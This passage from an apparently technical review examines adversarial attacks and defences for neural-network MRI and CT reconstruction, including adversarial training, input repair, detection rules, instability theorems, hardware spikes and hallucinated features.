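where the mean runs over the training scans and δ must stay within the budget ε. A second form adds a separate term for the clean input, and λ sets the balance between the two:

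min_θ mean [ L(f(z), x) + λ max_δ L(f(z + δ), x) ]

The first form also limits the loss on clean scans, because δ = 0 is within the budget and the worst loss can therefore never be lower than the clean loss. But training with it may still lead to a somewhat higher clean loss in exchange for a lower worst loss, which the second form discourages. Saberi and colleagues tried both on knee scans, with λ = 1. Under PGD, the first reached a PSNR of 33.99 dB and the second 33.61 dB, so the choice made little difference.

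Researchers can't compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it with an attack. For every batch of scans, they run the attack against the network's current weights, reconstruct the attacked scans, compare the reconstructions with the original reference images and update the weights. With ten PGD steps, each update needs about ten extra gradient calculations.

Because the reference image stays the same, the network learns to remove the perturbation. Calivá and colleagues also trained on worst cases, but theirs were small features the network had to keep.

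### A second network as the attacker

In *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, Raj, Bresler and Li avoided the repeated PGD runs by training a second network to produce the attack. This generator, G, takes the measurements y and returns a perturbation G(y) in a single pass. Training alternates between updating G to increase the reconstruction error and updating the reconstruction network to reduce its combined error on clean and attacked measurements. A penalty on large perturbations replaces a strict limit on their size.

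Raj and colleagues begin training with clean data alone, because the early reconstructions are so poor that the perturbations would be close to random. Later they split each batch into four parts and tune G to each part in turn, which produces stronger perturbations.

For a linear reconstruction method, they also derive what adversarial training converges to. They assume that all image patterns are equally common and that the attacker uses the same perturbation for every image. An exact inverse multiplies a pattern with singular value σ by 1/σ. Adversarial training keeps this factor for the well-measured patterns and caps it for the weakest. If only one pattern reaches the cap, its factor becomes

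σ / (σ² + μ), with μ = λε² / (1 + λ)

This is Tikhonov regularisation applied to the weakest pattern alone. In the two-pixel scan, with λ = 1 and an L2 budget of 0.14, μ is 0.01. The largest amplification falls from 19.5 to 4.1, but without any attack the method recovers only about a fifth of the difference between the pixels. So in the linear case, adversarial training still trades detail for stability, and it sets the strength of the regularisation according to the attack that the designer expects.

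Raj and colleagues tested their deep networks on handwritten digits and photographs of faces, not on medical scans. They simulated 100 measurements of each 784-pixel digit and 1,000 measurements of each face, which had 12,288 values. They compared adversarial training with ordinary training, a penalty on large weights, and Parseval networks, which limit how much each layer can amplify its input. For the final test they attacked the networks with iterative gradient ascent instead of the attack-generating network G. This was a sound choice because, as Saberi and colleagues point out, attacks produced by a network often do less damage than iterative ones. Adversarial training gave the lowest error at almost every strength of attack.

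The experiments agree only partly with the linear theory. With the worse-conditioned of two types of measurement, the advantage of adversarial training grew with the strength of the attack, as expected. With the better-conditioned type, the advantage was roughly constant and appeared even on clean data, where the theory predicts none. Raj and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training is a good regulariser in general, so some of the gain may come from less overfitting and have little to do with attacks. The condition numbers were also modest, at about 2 and between 8 and 9, so the experiments give little evidence about badly conditioned scans.

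### Training with FGSM

FGSM takes the least computation to train on because it needs only one extra gradient calculation per update. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments on classifiers, training on one-step attacks gave almost no protection against iterative attacks. It is unclear whether reconstruction networks fail in the same way. None of the groups discussed here tested this directly by training with FGSM and attacking with PGD. Saberi and colleagues trained with ten PGD steps, and Raj and colleagues trained with a generator.

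When the loss compares the output with a reference image, the signs in an FGSM perturbation depend on the network's error on the clean scan, f(z) − x. A network could in principle learn to infer this error from the perturbation and correct it, much as classifiers learn to infer the label. One symptom would be a better score on attacked scans than on clean ones. An attack that uses no reference image, like that of Saberi and colleagues, cannot leak this information.

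The closest evidence comes from a related task, computing a CT image from an MRI scan so that a patient does not need both scans. In *RobMedNAS*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used data from 79 patients who had both on the same day. They replaced about half of the training images with FGSM versions at ε = 0.2, where 1 is the standard deviation of brightness in the scan, and tested with FGSM at ε = 0.06. The table gives the Dice score for bone, the most difficult region.

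| Network | Clean | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed U-Net | 0.786 | 0.539 |
| The same U-Net, trained with FGSM | 0.775 | 0.742 |
| Best design from random search | 0.801 | 0.678 |
| Best design from guided search | 0.782 | 0.712 |

FGSM training recovered most of the accuracy lost under attack but slightly reduced accuracy on clean scans. The FGSM-trained network did not score better on attacked scans than on clean ones in any of the four regions measured, so there is no sign of leakage. But the test used the same one-step attack as the training, which could give a false impression of robustness. The paper lists PGD and AutoAttack as stronger attacks that were not tested.

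The last two rows of the table come from a search for a network architecture that is robust without adversarial training. The search space contains about 3.4 × 10²⁶ variants of the U-Net, which differ in depth, filter count and connections. Each search trained 200 of them briefly on scans from a few patients and scored them under FGSM. The guided version used the earlier scores to choose the next candidate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran each search 15 times and then trained the best designs on the full data.

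Two features of this procedure probably make the result look better than it is. The best of the 15 winners was chosen by its score on the same seven test patients used for the reported results. The search also rewards any design that FGSM fails to damage, even if the attack fails only because the gradient is uninformative. The guided design also coped well with random noise, but that does not rule out gradient masking. An iterative attack would be a better check, especially one that transfers perturbations from another network.

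#### Attacking the scan path

In *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization*, Wattad, Shor and Bronstein (2025) apply FGSM to the sampling trajectory, the set of k-space positions that the scanner visits. For radial scans, they move every position u by ε·sign(∇ᵤL), so the scanner records slightly different frequencies from those planned. In a scan with parallel lines, the scanner either records or skips each line, so they instead switch eight lines on or off according to the size of the gradient.

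Wattad and colleagues aimed to make networks work on data from other scanners. They trained a U-Net and a transformer on fastMRI brain scans and tested them on M4Raw, a set of brain scans from low-field machines. With a fixed sampling pattern, FGSM training changed the average PSNR by between −0.15 and +0.41 dB, depending on the network and type of scan. Random shifts of the trajectory changed it by between −0.46 and +0.57 dB. Both methods sometimes lowered PSNR, so the paper's claim that they consistently improve it is too strong. The trained networks were not attacked, so the study doesn't test adversarial robustness, but it is one of the few defence-like experiments to include a second source of scans.

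### Smoothing inside the network

Smoothed unrolling (SMUG) changes the learned part of an unrolled network. In each round, it makes P copies of the current image xₜ, adds different Gaussian noise to each, passes them all through the learned correction D and averages the outputs:

u = (D(xₜ + η₁) + D(xₜ + η₂) + … + D(xₜ + η_P)) / P

The data-consistency step then uses u in place of a single corrected image. Training includes the averaging, so the network learns to work with noisy copies.

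The idea comes from randomised smoothing, a defence for classifiers. If the added noise is strong compared with the attack, noisy copies of a clean image and of its attacked version look almost alike, so the network's average outputs for the two must be similar, whatever the network does. This argument gives a proven guarantee for classifiers.

The argument for smoothing is weaker when the attack has an L∞ budget. Saberi and colleagues tested SMUG with both ε and the standard deviation of the noise set to 0.01. An attack that changes all 102,400 pixels of an image by 0.01 has an L2 norm of 3.2. Along the direction of the attack, the noise has a typical size of only 0.01, because its changes at different pixels mostly cancel. The noisy copies of the clean and attacked images therefore remain easy to distinguish, and smoothing gives no useful guarantee. A guarantee would require much stronger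 noise, but averaging over noisier copies blurs the image.

SMUG also leaves the data-consistency step unchanged. When Zhang, Jia and colleagues attacked an unrolled network on multi-coil data, they found that the first large amplification occurred in this step.

This defence needs moderately more computing resources. Saberi and colleagues measured a training time of about 1,548 minutes with ten noisy copies per round, compared with 1,200 for adversarial training. A reconstruction took 0.05 minutes instead of 0.04 and needed 2.9 GB of memory instead of 0.7.

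### Repairing the input

Saberi and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, leave the trained network unchanged and look for a clean input close to the attacked one. Their search relies on a consistency check. A good reconstruction should survive a second, simulated scan with a different sampling pattern. The method works as follows:

1. Reconstruct an image from the zero-filled image z, which may be under attack.
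2. Simulate a new scan of that image. Keep the central k-space lines, shift the other recorded lines by one position, and add a little noise to match a real scan.
3. Reconstruct a second image from the simulated data with the same network.
4. Compute what the original scan would have recorded if the second image were the true one, and measure the L2 distance from the data actually recorded.
5. Do the same for the other possible shifts and average the distances. At R = 4 there are three shifts.
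6. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to z, and move each value of z by α against the sign of its derivative.
7. Clip z so that no value differs from the attacked input by more than ε.
8. Go back to step 1 until the average stops falling.

Steps 6 and 7 are the update rule of the least-likely-class attack, used here to reduce an inconsistency.

An attack on an unrolled network does most of its damage at the skipped positions, so comparing the first reconstruction with the recorded data doesn't reveal it. The check works because the simulated scan records some of the positions that the real scan skipped, so the second reconstruction uses the damaged values as data. Its errors then spread to the originally recorded positions, where they show up as differences from the true data.

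Saberi and colleagues note that their method does not extend naturally to networks without a data-consistency step, such as a plain U-Net.

#### Results on knees and brains

The main tests used multi-coil fastMRI scans, with 15 coils for the knee and 20 for the brain, at R = 4 with regularly spaced lines. The target was a version of MoDL, an unrolled network, with ten rounds. The attacks perturbed the zero-filled image and used no reference image. Without a defence, PGD with ε = 0.01 reduced the average PSNR on knees to 16.30 dB. The defences gave these values, in decibels:

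| Defence | Knee, PGD, ε = 0.01 | Knee, PGD, ε = 0.02 | Brain, PGD, ε = 0.01 | Brain, FGSM, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMUG | 28.22 | 21.86 | 29.67 | 36.24 |
| Adversarial training | 33.99 | 30.91 | 34.03 | 35.61 |
| Input repair | 35.14 | 33.25 | 36.41 | 36.24 |
| Input repair with adversarial training | 36.57 | 33.42 | 35.63 | 36.06 |

The last column shows why FGSM is a poor test of a defence. SMUG ties with input repair for first place under FGSM, but falls almost 7 dB behind it under PGD with the same budget on the same kind of scan. A study that used only FGSM would have recommended SMUG, which also needs far less computation.

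Adversarial training removed the artefacts but blurred the image, and nobody in these experiments counted how many small lesions survived each defence.

When ε doubled, SMUG lost 6.4 dB, adversarial training 3.1 dB and input repair 1.9 dB. Part of input repair's advantage comes from the set-up, because adversarial training had prepared the network for ε = 0.01, whereas input repair could search up to the doubled ε. Saberi and colleagues also tried a blind version of input repair that isn't given ε. It starts with ε = 0.04 and reduces it until the inconsistency stops falling. On knee images attacked with ε = 0.01, it reached 34.72 dB, 0.42 dB less than the version given ε.

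Input repair did not score highest in every comparison. With randomly spaced lines, adversarial training scored 32.22 dB and input repair 31.82 dB, while the two together reached 34.12 dB. Combining them also helped on knee images but not on brain images under PGD. Saberi and colleagues implemented SMUG themselves, and its developers might have tuned it differently, so that comparison needs some caution.

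Other methods that need no retraining did worse on the knee scans. Compressing the zero-filled image as a JPEG raised the PSNR from 16.30 to 17.29 dB, and total-variation denoising raised it only to 16.36 dB. A zero-filled image is full of aliasing, which the network must receive unaltered. A stronger filter would remove some of the aliasing along with the attack, so the image would no longer match the forward operator. Averaging 50 reconstructions from noisy copies of the data did better, at 30.71 dB, but blurred the result.

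Input repair also improved four other unrolled networks. It raised the PSNR under attack from 24.24 to 29.52 dB for the E2E-VarNet, and from 19.63 to 34.81 dB for a recurrent inference machine. The method cannot make a network perform better than it does on clean data. When Saberi and colleagues repaired inputs for a MoDL network whose training had stopped after one epoch, they got 30.19 dB instead of 35.14 dB. They also applied the method to simulated spikes in k-space, a fault that can occur in real scanners.

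### Attacks that take the defence into account

The attacks in the table target only the network, not the repair that follows. An attacker who knows about the repair could choose a different perturbation. Many defences for classifiers have failed against such adaptive attacks, so these are the proper test.

Saberi and colleagues let their adaptive attack maximise

L(f(z + δ), f(z)) + λ g(z + δ)

The first term is the damage to the undefended reconstruction, and g is the inconsistency that remains after the repair. To compute the gradient of g, the attack has to differentiate through the repair. They wrote out T repair steps in sequence, as in an unrolled network, and gave the attacker the exact noise that the defence would add. They also tried several values of λ and kept the most harmful, 5.

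Because long runs are expensive, the test used 75 knee slices. The defence ran either for the same T steps or until it converged:

| Attack | Undefended | Repair with T steps | Repair until convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 16.16 | – | 34.69 |
| Adaptive, T = 10 | 19.23 | 29.47 | 34.34 |
| Adaptive, T = 25 | 19.32 | 32.79 | 34.16 |
| Adaptive, T = 50 | 19.96 | 33.39 | 34.14 |
| Adaptive, T = 100 | 21.02 | 33.78 | 34.01 |

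The strongest adaptive attack lowered the PSNR of the fully repaired images by only 0.68 dB. The repair took about 100 steps on average to converge in that case, so an attack with T = 100 covers nearly all of it. Two further checks found no sign of gradient masking, since PGD did more damage than FGSM and doubling ε increased the damage further.

Stopping the repair after ten steps gave results about 5 dB worse than running it to the end. Saberi and colleagues attribute this to the attack, which they had designed for exactly ten steps. But they give no result for ten repair steps against ordinary PGD, so ten steps may simply be too few.

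This test is much more demanding than those most defences in medical imaging have faced, but the attack maximises the inconsistency left after the repair rather than directly maximising the error in the repaired image, which is what would harm a patient. An attacker might do better by searching for an image that is wrong but consistent.

Saberi and colleagues argue that this is hardly possible, because passing the check requires a good reconstruction at the skipped positions. The argument is convincing for large, noise-like errors, which a second scan and reconstruction would amplify. It is weaker for a realistic false detail. If the network faithfully reconstructs that detail from any sampling pattern, the second image will look like the first, and both will agree with the recorded data. This requires that the original scan barely detect the detail, but an attacker who wants to insert something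 under data consistency has to meet that condition anyway.

### Detecting an attack

The same check can also raise an alarm without repairing anything. Let x₁ be the first reconstruction and x₂ the one from the simulated scan. Their relative disagreements with the recorded data y are

ζ₁ = ‖y − Ex₁‖₂ / ‖y‖₂

ζ₂ = ‖y − Ex₂‖₂ / ‖y‖₂

For a clean scan, ζ₁ and ζ₂ are both small and nearly equal. Under attack, ζ₁ stays small and ζ₂ grows, so the rule classifies the scan as attacked if ζ₂ − ζ₁ reaches a threshold τ. The rule needs only two reconstructions. In plots for knees and brains, the values for clean scans were clearly separate from those for scans attacked with FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.01 and 0.02.

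Buğday and colleagues tried to detect their attack by comparing the network's output with a total-variation reconstruction, but failed. The new rule has an advantage because it compares two outputs of the same network, which should disagree much less on clean scans. The two results are not directly comparable, because Buğday and colleagues aimed to produce a small false line, whereas Saberi and colleagues tested only attacks that damage the whole image.

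A small detail produces a much weaker signal. By the triangle inequality,

ζ₂ − ζ₁ ≤ ‖E(x₁ − x₂)‖₂ / ‖y‖₂

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are images of 320 by 320 pixels with a root-mean-square brightness of a quarter of the peak, and they differ only in a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, by half the peak brightness. The L2 norm of the patch is then about 3% of that of the image, and the difference between ζ₂ and ζ₁ can be at most about the same. Whether this difference reaches τ depends on how much clean scans vary. If both reconstructions contain the false patch, comparing them will not reveal it.

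The threshold also depends on the type of scan. Saberi and colleagues expect this because unrolled networks are sensitive to the noise level and the acceleration, and they suggest setting τ in advance for each trained network. A hospital would have to set τ for every protocol it uses. An unfamiliar scanner could cause false alarms or suppress real ones, and the experiments do not show how often this would happen.

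The attack in the table increases g, which makes the inconsistency larger and easier to detect. An adaptive attack designed to evade the detector would keep the damage high and the inconsistency low by giving the second term a negative sign. Saberi and colleagues treat detection as a side result and do not report such a test.

### The price of a repair

Repairing an attacked input took 6.78 minutes and 21.3 GB of memory, compared with 0.04 minutes and 0.7 GB for a reconstruction by the adversarially trained network. If the 6.78 minutes is for a single slice, as the time per iteration suggests, repairing an attacked knee scan of 35 slices would take about four hours.

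Saberi and colleagues argue that their method takes less computing time overall, because adversarial training took about 20 hours and must be repeated when the expected attack changes. By their own figures, repairing about 180 attacked images uses up the time saved. Clean images take far less time, since the repair effectively converges in one iteration and hardly changes them. In a clinic where nearly all scans are clean, the average delay would therefore be short, but the few attacked scans, whose first reconstruction cannot be trusted, would take much longer.

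No radiologist read the repaired images for diagnosis. The measurements of image quality came from fastMRI and, in a separate test, from photographs of faces. A 19 dB gain in PSNR is clearly a large improvement to a badly degraded image, but PSNR does not measure whether a repaired knee image still shows a small tear, or whether the repair would remove a false tear.

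## Whether such errors arise without an attacker

Thermal noise, faulty hardware and unusual anatomy affect the data a network receives in a hospital, even though nobody there searches for worst-case perturbations. Mathematicians have asked when such disturbances must cause errors. One research group has simulated a hardware fault, and others have found false details in reconstructions made without an attack.

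### Two patients with nearly the same measurements

*The Troublesome Kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020; peer-reviewed version in *SIAM Review*, 2025) traces both instability and hallucination to the kernel of the forward operator E, the set of image patterns that E turns into zeros. Most of the paper's theorems apply to any reconstruction method, classical or learned, and they extend to scans with no such patterns if E is ill-conditioned.

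The theorem on instability concerns two images, x and x′, whose measurements are almost the same. They could show one knee with a tear and the same knee without it. The core of the argument is short:

1. Let D = ‖x − x′‖ be the size of the difference between the images, and η = ‖Ex − Ex′‖ the size of the difference between their measurements. The theorem matters when η is much smaller than D.
2. Suppose that a method f reconstructs both images with an error of at most t.
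3. The two reconstructions must then lie almost as far apart as the true images. By the triangle inequality, the distance between them is at least D − 2t.
4. A change of size η in the input therefore changes the output by at least D − 2t, so the method amplifies this change by a factor of at least (D − 2t)/η.

With D = 1, η = 0.01 and t = 0.1, the factor is at least 80. For a less accurate method with t = 0.4, it is at least 20, and for a perfect method it is at least 100. If η is zero, both patients produce the same data, so every method has an error of D/2 or more on at least one of them.

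Gottschling and colleagues add that a method is also unstable if it recovers x well and x′ poorly. By the same inequality, this is true only if the error on x′ is clearly larger than D. A method that returned x for both patients would be perfectly stable, yet its error on x′ would be D.

Standard training can push a network towards instability, because it rewards a low error on every training image and usually has no term that penalises amplifying small changes in the measurements. If the training set contains two images with nearly equal measurements, driving the error on both towards zero makes the network unstable. Gottschling and colleagues consider it difficult to find a training strategy that best balances accuracy and stability.

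How much this matters for patients depends on whether real images come in such pairs. A small, compact lesion does not fit the premise well because it spreads its signal over nearly all spatial frequencies. A single-coil scan at R = 4 therefore records about a quarter of the lesion's energy, or half of its L2 norm. With η = D/2, the amplification that the inequality requires is at most 2, which few people would call unstable. At R = 8, it is at most 2.8.

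Deleting the recorded frequencies from a patch makes it completely undetectable to the scan. At R = 4, the patch keeps about three quarters of its energy and is still recognisable, but faint ripples or ghost copies appear elsewhere in the image. Two real patients would rarely differ in exactly that way. The theorem therefore applies most clearly to differences that the scan barely records, and it does not establish how common these are in human anatomy.

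### Stable methods can also hallucinate

Another theorem shows that a method can insert a false detail without being unstable. Let d be a detail that changes the measurements by at most δ, so that ‖Ed‖ ≤ δ. Suppose that f reconstructs the image with the detail, x + d, to within δ and never amplifies a change by more than a factor L.

Now scan a patient without the detail, with noise e of size at most δ. The measurements Ex + e and E(x + d) differ by at most 2δ, so the two reconstructions differ by at most 2Lδ. The result for the second patient is

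f(Ex + e) = x + d + z, with ‖z‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ

For δ = 0.01, L = 5 and a detail of size 1, the remainder z has a size of at most 0.11. The image of a patient without the lesion would therefore show the lesion almost in full. This error does not require unlucky noise, because the result holds for every e of size up to δ, including zero.

Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated brain scan that recorded 20% of k-space. They added a thumb and a Mickey Mouse figure to a brain image and trained a network to reconstruct the altered image accurately. The measurements contained a clear trace of the thumb but none of the mouse. When the network then reconstructed the original image, the mouse appeared and the thumb did not, as the theorem predicts. In a simulated CT scan from 50 angles, another network likewise added the letters "SIAM" to an image that lacked them.

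These demonstrations confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs, because the researchers chose the details and trained the networks to reproduce them. The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for a compact lesion at R = 4, because δ would have to be about half the size of the lesion. The limit on z would then be larger than that half, and with L = 1 it would already exceed the size of the lesion.

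A further theorem shows that a method can perform well on a training or test set and still hallucinate often on other images. For any finite set of images on which a method has a small error, there are infinitely many larger collections that contain the set and on which the method hallucinates with high probability. But if the designer has information about the whole of such a collection in advance, an algorithm can compute a network that does not hallucinate on it. The proof does not establish whether the scans of real patients form one of the bad collections.

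### How likely harmful noise is

Gottschling and colleagues show that, under the conditions of the instability theorem, harmful perturbations fill at least a small ball in the space of all possible measurements, so a perturbation can cause damage without every value being exactly right. Gaussian noise, the usual model of thermal noise in MRI, can in principle take any value, so it has a nonzero probability of landing in that ball. In this sense, they conclude that instabilities and hallucinations, if they occur, are not rare events.

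A nonzero probability can still be far too small to matter. A single-coil scan of 320 by 320 pixels at R = 4 has 25,600 complex measurements, or 51,200 real numbers. If the noise in each has a standard deviation of σ, its total L2 norm is almost always close to 226σ. The chance that the noise lands inside a ball of half that radius is highest when the ball is centred at zero, where Gaussian noise is densest, and even then it is below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰.

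The set of harmful perturbations may be much larger than one ball, however. Suppose that only the part of the noise along a single direction does harm, and that an attack with the same total norm of 226σ points entirely in that direction. Random noise has a typical component of just σ along it. Whether noise ever causes trouble then depends on how much of the attack's strength is enough to do damage:

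| Share of the attack's strength that already does harm | Chance that random noise reaches it |
|---|---|
| One tenth | About 10⁻¹¹³ |
| One fiftieth | About 3 in a million |
| One hundredth | About 1.2% |

All three cases satisfy the theorem, but the risk is negligible in the first, while in the last a busy hospital would see such errors every day. Errors would be more likely than in these cases if a network had many harmful directions. Finding out how likely they are for a particular network requires measuring how it responds as perturbations shrink, or reconstructing many scans with fresh noise.

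In the knee experiments of Genzel and colleagues, random noise barely affected the networks on average, but an average could hide an occasional false detail.

Gottschling and colleagues also prove that, for any probability below one, there is a Gaussian noise distribution with a small mean that causes the failure with at least that probability. The simplest way to get such a distribution is to centre it on a harmful perturbation and keep the random part small, in which case the mean alone would work as an attack. Thermal noise has a mean of zero, so this part of the theorem describes a scanner with a constant offset that happens to be harmful.

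In one of the two experiments that accompany the theorem, the researchers added zero-mean Gaussian noise to an image, then simulated a scan that kept 33% of k-space. The reconstruction by Deep MRI, the unrolled network that Antun and colleagues had attacked, lost an important feature but otherwise looked realistic. This is direct evidence that ordinary noise can cause a hallucination, but one example is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and published examples are likely to be striking.

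In the other experiment, Gottschling and colleagues tested AUTOMAP with noise that had a nonzero mean. They based the mean on worst-case perturbations computed for a different image, and the noise still produced severe artefacts. A fixed disturbance, such as a persistent hardware fault, could therefore harm many patients' scans, which makes it more worrying than a single unlucky noise pattern. The artefacts in this experiment looked so unphysical that a practitioner would easily recognise the failure.

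Saberi and colleagues cite the theorem to support the view that worst-case perturbations are not rare. The theorem does support the claim that these perturbations have a nonzero probability, but it gives clinics no reason to expect them from thermal noise.

### Stable networks that no algorithm can find

Better training cannot always fix a needlessly unstable network. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved that for some problems a stable and accurate network exists, but no algorithm can produce it, however much data and computing power it uses. Whether an algorithm can succeed also depends on the accuracy required. The obstacle here is computing the network's weights, whereas in the two-patient argument no method of any kind can be both stable and accurate.

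The result applies to specially constructed classes of problems and does not predict that a given MRI network will fail. According to *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction*, the same analysis also shows that an accurate and stable network can be obtained under certain conditions, with FIRENET as an example. One condition is sparsity in levels, meaning that an image needs only a limited number of significant coefficients at each scale of detail. By the two-patient inequality, any such guarantee must exclude pairs of clearly different images with nearly equal measurements. A hospital would have to check that its patients' images at least approximately meet the conditions before relying on the guarantee.

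### Spikes from faulty hardware

Besides thermal noise, electromagnetic spikes can disturb a scan. Fluctuating power in the gradient coils or poor shielding of the room can cause these spikes, which change isolated values in k-space. Each value corresponds to one pattern of stripes, so a strong spike covers the whole image with stripes, and several spikes produce a weave known as a herringbone artefact. Radiologists can see this artefact even in a full scan.

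Saberi and colleagues asked whether spikes too weak to see in the input could still upset a network. They modelled the fault as

ỹ = y + ξ₁e₁ + ξ₂e₂ + … + ξ₂₅e₂₅

where each e is zero except at one measurement, and ξ is the strength of the spike there. They drew the 25 positions at random, favouring low frequencies because spikes there produce more obvious stripes. No spike could exceed 6% of the largest value in the measurements. Away from the centre of k-space, that can still be many times the signal at the same position. Ten steps of PGD then chose the strengths that changed the reconstruction most.

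The zero-filled image looked the same with and without the spikes, but the MoDL network's reconstruction contained artefacts similar to the herringbone pattern. The group's method for repairing the input largely removed them, with an average PSNR of 33.22 dB and an SSIM of 0.94 over the full test set.

Saberi and colleagues call this a realistic scenario, which is fair for the type of fault but less so for the spike strengths, because PGD chose them and a failing power supply would not optimize them. The experiment therefore shows what a few weak spikes could do in a bad case, but does not show how often real ones would do it. As written, the model also simplifies the fault by placing each spike in a single measurement from a single coil, whereas interference from outside the scanner would probably reach several coils at once.

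Even so, the gap between worst-case and ordinary errors is much narrower for spikes than for thermal noise. If the network responds roughly linearly, the optimised spikes can cause an L2 error at most √25, or 5, times the typical error from spikes at the maximum strength with random phases. For an attack that can set all 25,600 measurements of a single-coil scan, the corresponding limit is 160 times. Random spikes of similar strength could therefore cause a substantial fraction of the worst-case error. Testing the network on spikes with random strengths would show how large that fraction is, and service records could show how often scanners produce such spikes.

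Hardware faults can also create plausible findings directly. Among the problems that may affect reconstruction, Saberi and colleagues cite a case report by Kashani, Khan and colleagues (2020) in which a malfunctioning head coil produced artefacts during an examination for childhood epilepsy. The artefacts mimicked a malformation of the brain's cortex. A false finding in a scan therefore does not prove that a neural network caused it. Patient movement is another ordinary disturbance and, like many hardware faults, is hard to model mathematically.

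### False details in reconstructions nobody attacked

The public fastMRI challenges let researchers look for false details in the output of many networks. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020) describes the second challenge, which used 7,299 clinical brain scans. The organisers withheld the full data for 894 of them and received 19 submissions from eight groups. Radiologists assessed how well the images showed disease, and a separate track tested the networks on scanners from outside the training set. One team came first in both SSIM and the radiologists' ratings, but the organisers identified failures common to several submissions.

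In a passage that Gottschling and colleagues quote, the organisers call hallucinated features unacceptable, and especially problematic when they imitate normal structures that are absent or actually abnormal. In the second case, the reconstruction shows healthy-looking anatomy where there is disease. A radiologist has even less reason to question such an image than one with an added lesion.

Gottschling and colleagues reproduce an example from the challenge in which a network called XPDNet, at R = 4, created realistic features that were not in the reference image. They found similar features in the output of the challenge's baseline variational network at R = 8. They label both examples noiseless. If nothing disturbed the measurements, then no perturbation, deliberate or accidental, caused these errors. The networks filled in what the scan had skipped with plausible but incorrect features.

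In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, a paper from the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) took a CT image made from a full set of measurements, reduced its resolution by a factor of four and used a neural network to restore it. The output contained two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that were not in the original. Nobody could have identified all of these errors from the output alone. By contrast, the paper also shows a scan with too narrow a range of angles, where line artefacts are obvious and easy to trace to their cause. The network in the bowel example enlarges finished images, so the example is only indirect evidence about reconstruction from raw data.

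Granstedt and colleagues also write that clinical samples have recently confirmed earlier warnings about misdiagnosis from false structures. Cases from clinical practice are important because they show that the problem is not confined to laboratory simulations. But they rarely come with the information needed to establish a cause. A false or missing feature could result from any of the following:

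- The scan recorded too little of the feature, and the network replaced it with something more common in its training data.
- The patient, scanner or protocol differed from those in the training data.
- Noise or a hardware fault happened to disturb the measurements in a direction to which the network is highly sensitive.

Only a false feature caused by a particular noise pattern is an accidental version of an adversarial attack. If a hospital has kept the raw data, it can test for this by repeating the reconstruction many times, each time adding fresh noise no stronger than the scanner's own. A false feature that disappears in most of the repeats depended on the particular noise pattern. If it persists, the more likely cause is missing information, unfamiliar input or a disturbance much stronger than the added noise. Reconstructing the same data with a classical method can help to separate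 these possibilities, but it cannot prove what the patient's anatomy looks like.

These observations don't give an error rate either. The challenge had the full scan for comparison, but a clinic that accelerates a scan doesn't, so it will miss the most plausible errors. Published examples are also selected because something went wrong. Reliable rates would have to come from systematic comparisons of products already in use. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) cites a comparative evaluation by Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, which covers the diagnostic gains and potential risks of the commercial reconstruction product Deep Resolve Boost in brain and nerve imaging.

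### Deliberate attacks on a scanner

Saberi and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone could inject an adversarial perturbation into a closed MRI reconstruction pipeline. To carry out such an attack on a patient's scan, someone would need to:

- obtain the trained network or a close substitute, together with details of the sampling pattern and the coil sensitivities;
- change the raw data or the zero-filled image after the scan and before the network processes it;
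- compute the perturbation quickly enough that the delay does not attract attention.

The third obstacle may be smaller than it looks. The perturbations in the AUTOMAP experiment worked on a different image from the one the researchers had computed them for, so an attacker might prepare one in advance. It is less clear that this would work on a multi-coil scanner, where coil sensitivities vary from patient to patient, or with a false lesion that must appear in a particular place.

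A person who can alter data inside the scanner's computer may well be able to alter the finished image too, and ordinary image editing requires no knowledge of the network. An adversarial perturbation therefore has an advantage mainly where the attacker can reach the raw data but not the final image, or where someone might later repeat the reconstruction from the raw data as a check. Hospitals that send raw data to an outside server for reconstruction create more such opportunities than those that keep everything within one closed machine.

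### How FDA scientists classify these errors

Regulators have to evaluate a device regardless of whether its errors come from noise, missing data or an attacker. Granstedt and colleagues work in the FDA office that studies imaging devices and software, but their article is a research paper, not official guidance. They note that there is no universally recognised definition of hallucination for medical devices, and they propose defining it as an error plausible enough to pass a threshold. The threshold depends on the task and on the expertise of the person or program using the output. They call a hallucination impactful if it worsens the device's performance and benign if it has no significant effect.

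This definition covers attack outputs and accidental errors equally. It also explains why counting errors is not enough. A new device could make fewer harmful errors than an old one and still lead to worse care, because doctors allow for artefacts they recognise but may trust a plausible false detail. A benign error can also become harmful later if another doctor bases a decision on the same image.

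However, the threshold is hard to set. Granstedt and colleagues leave the necessary studies to others and acknowledge that plausibility varies even between people with similar jobs. They recommend testing devices on benchmark images with diagnoses confirmed by follow-up. They also recommend testing several tasks, such as detecting a disease and measuring its extent, because improving performance on one task can worsen it on another. Attack experiments could add worst cases to such a test.
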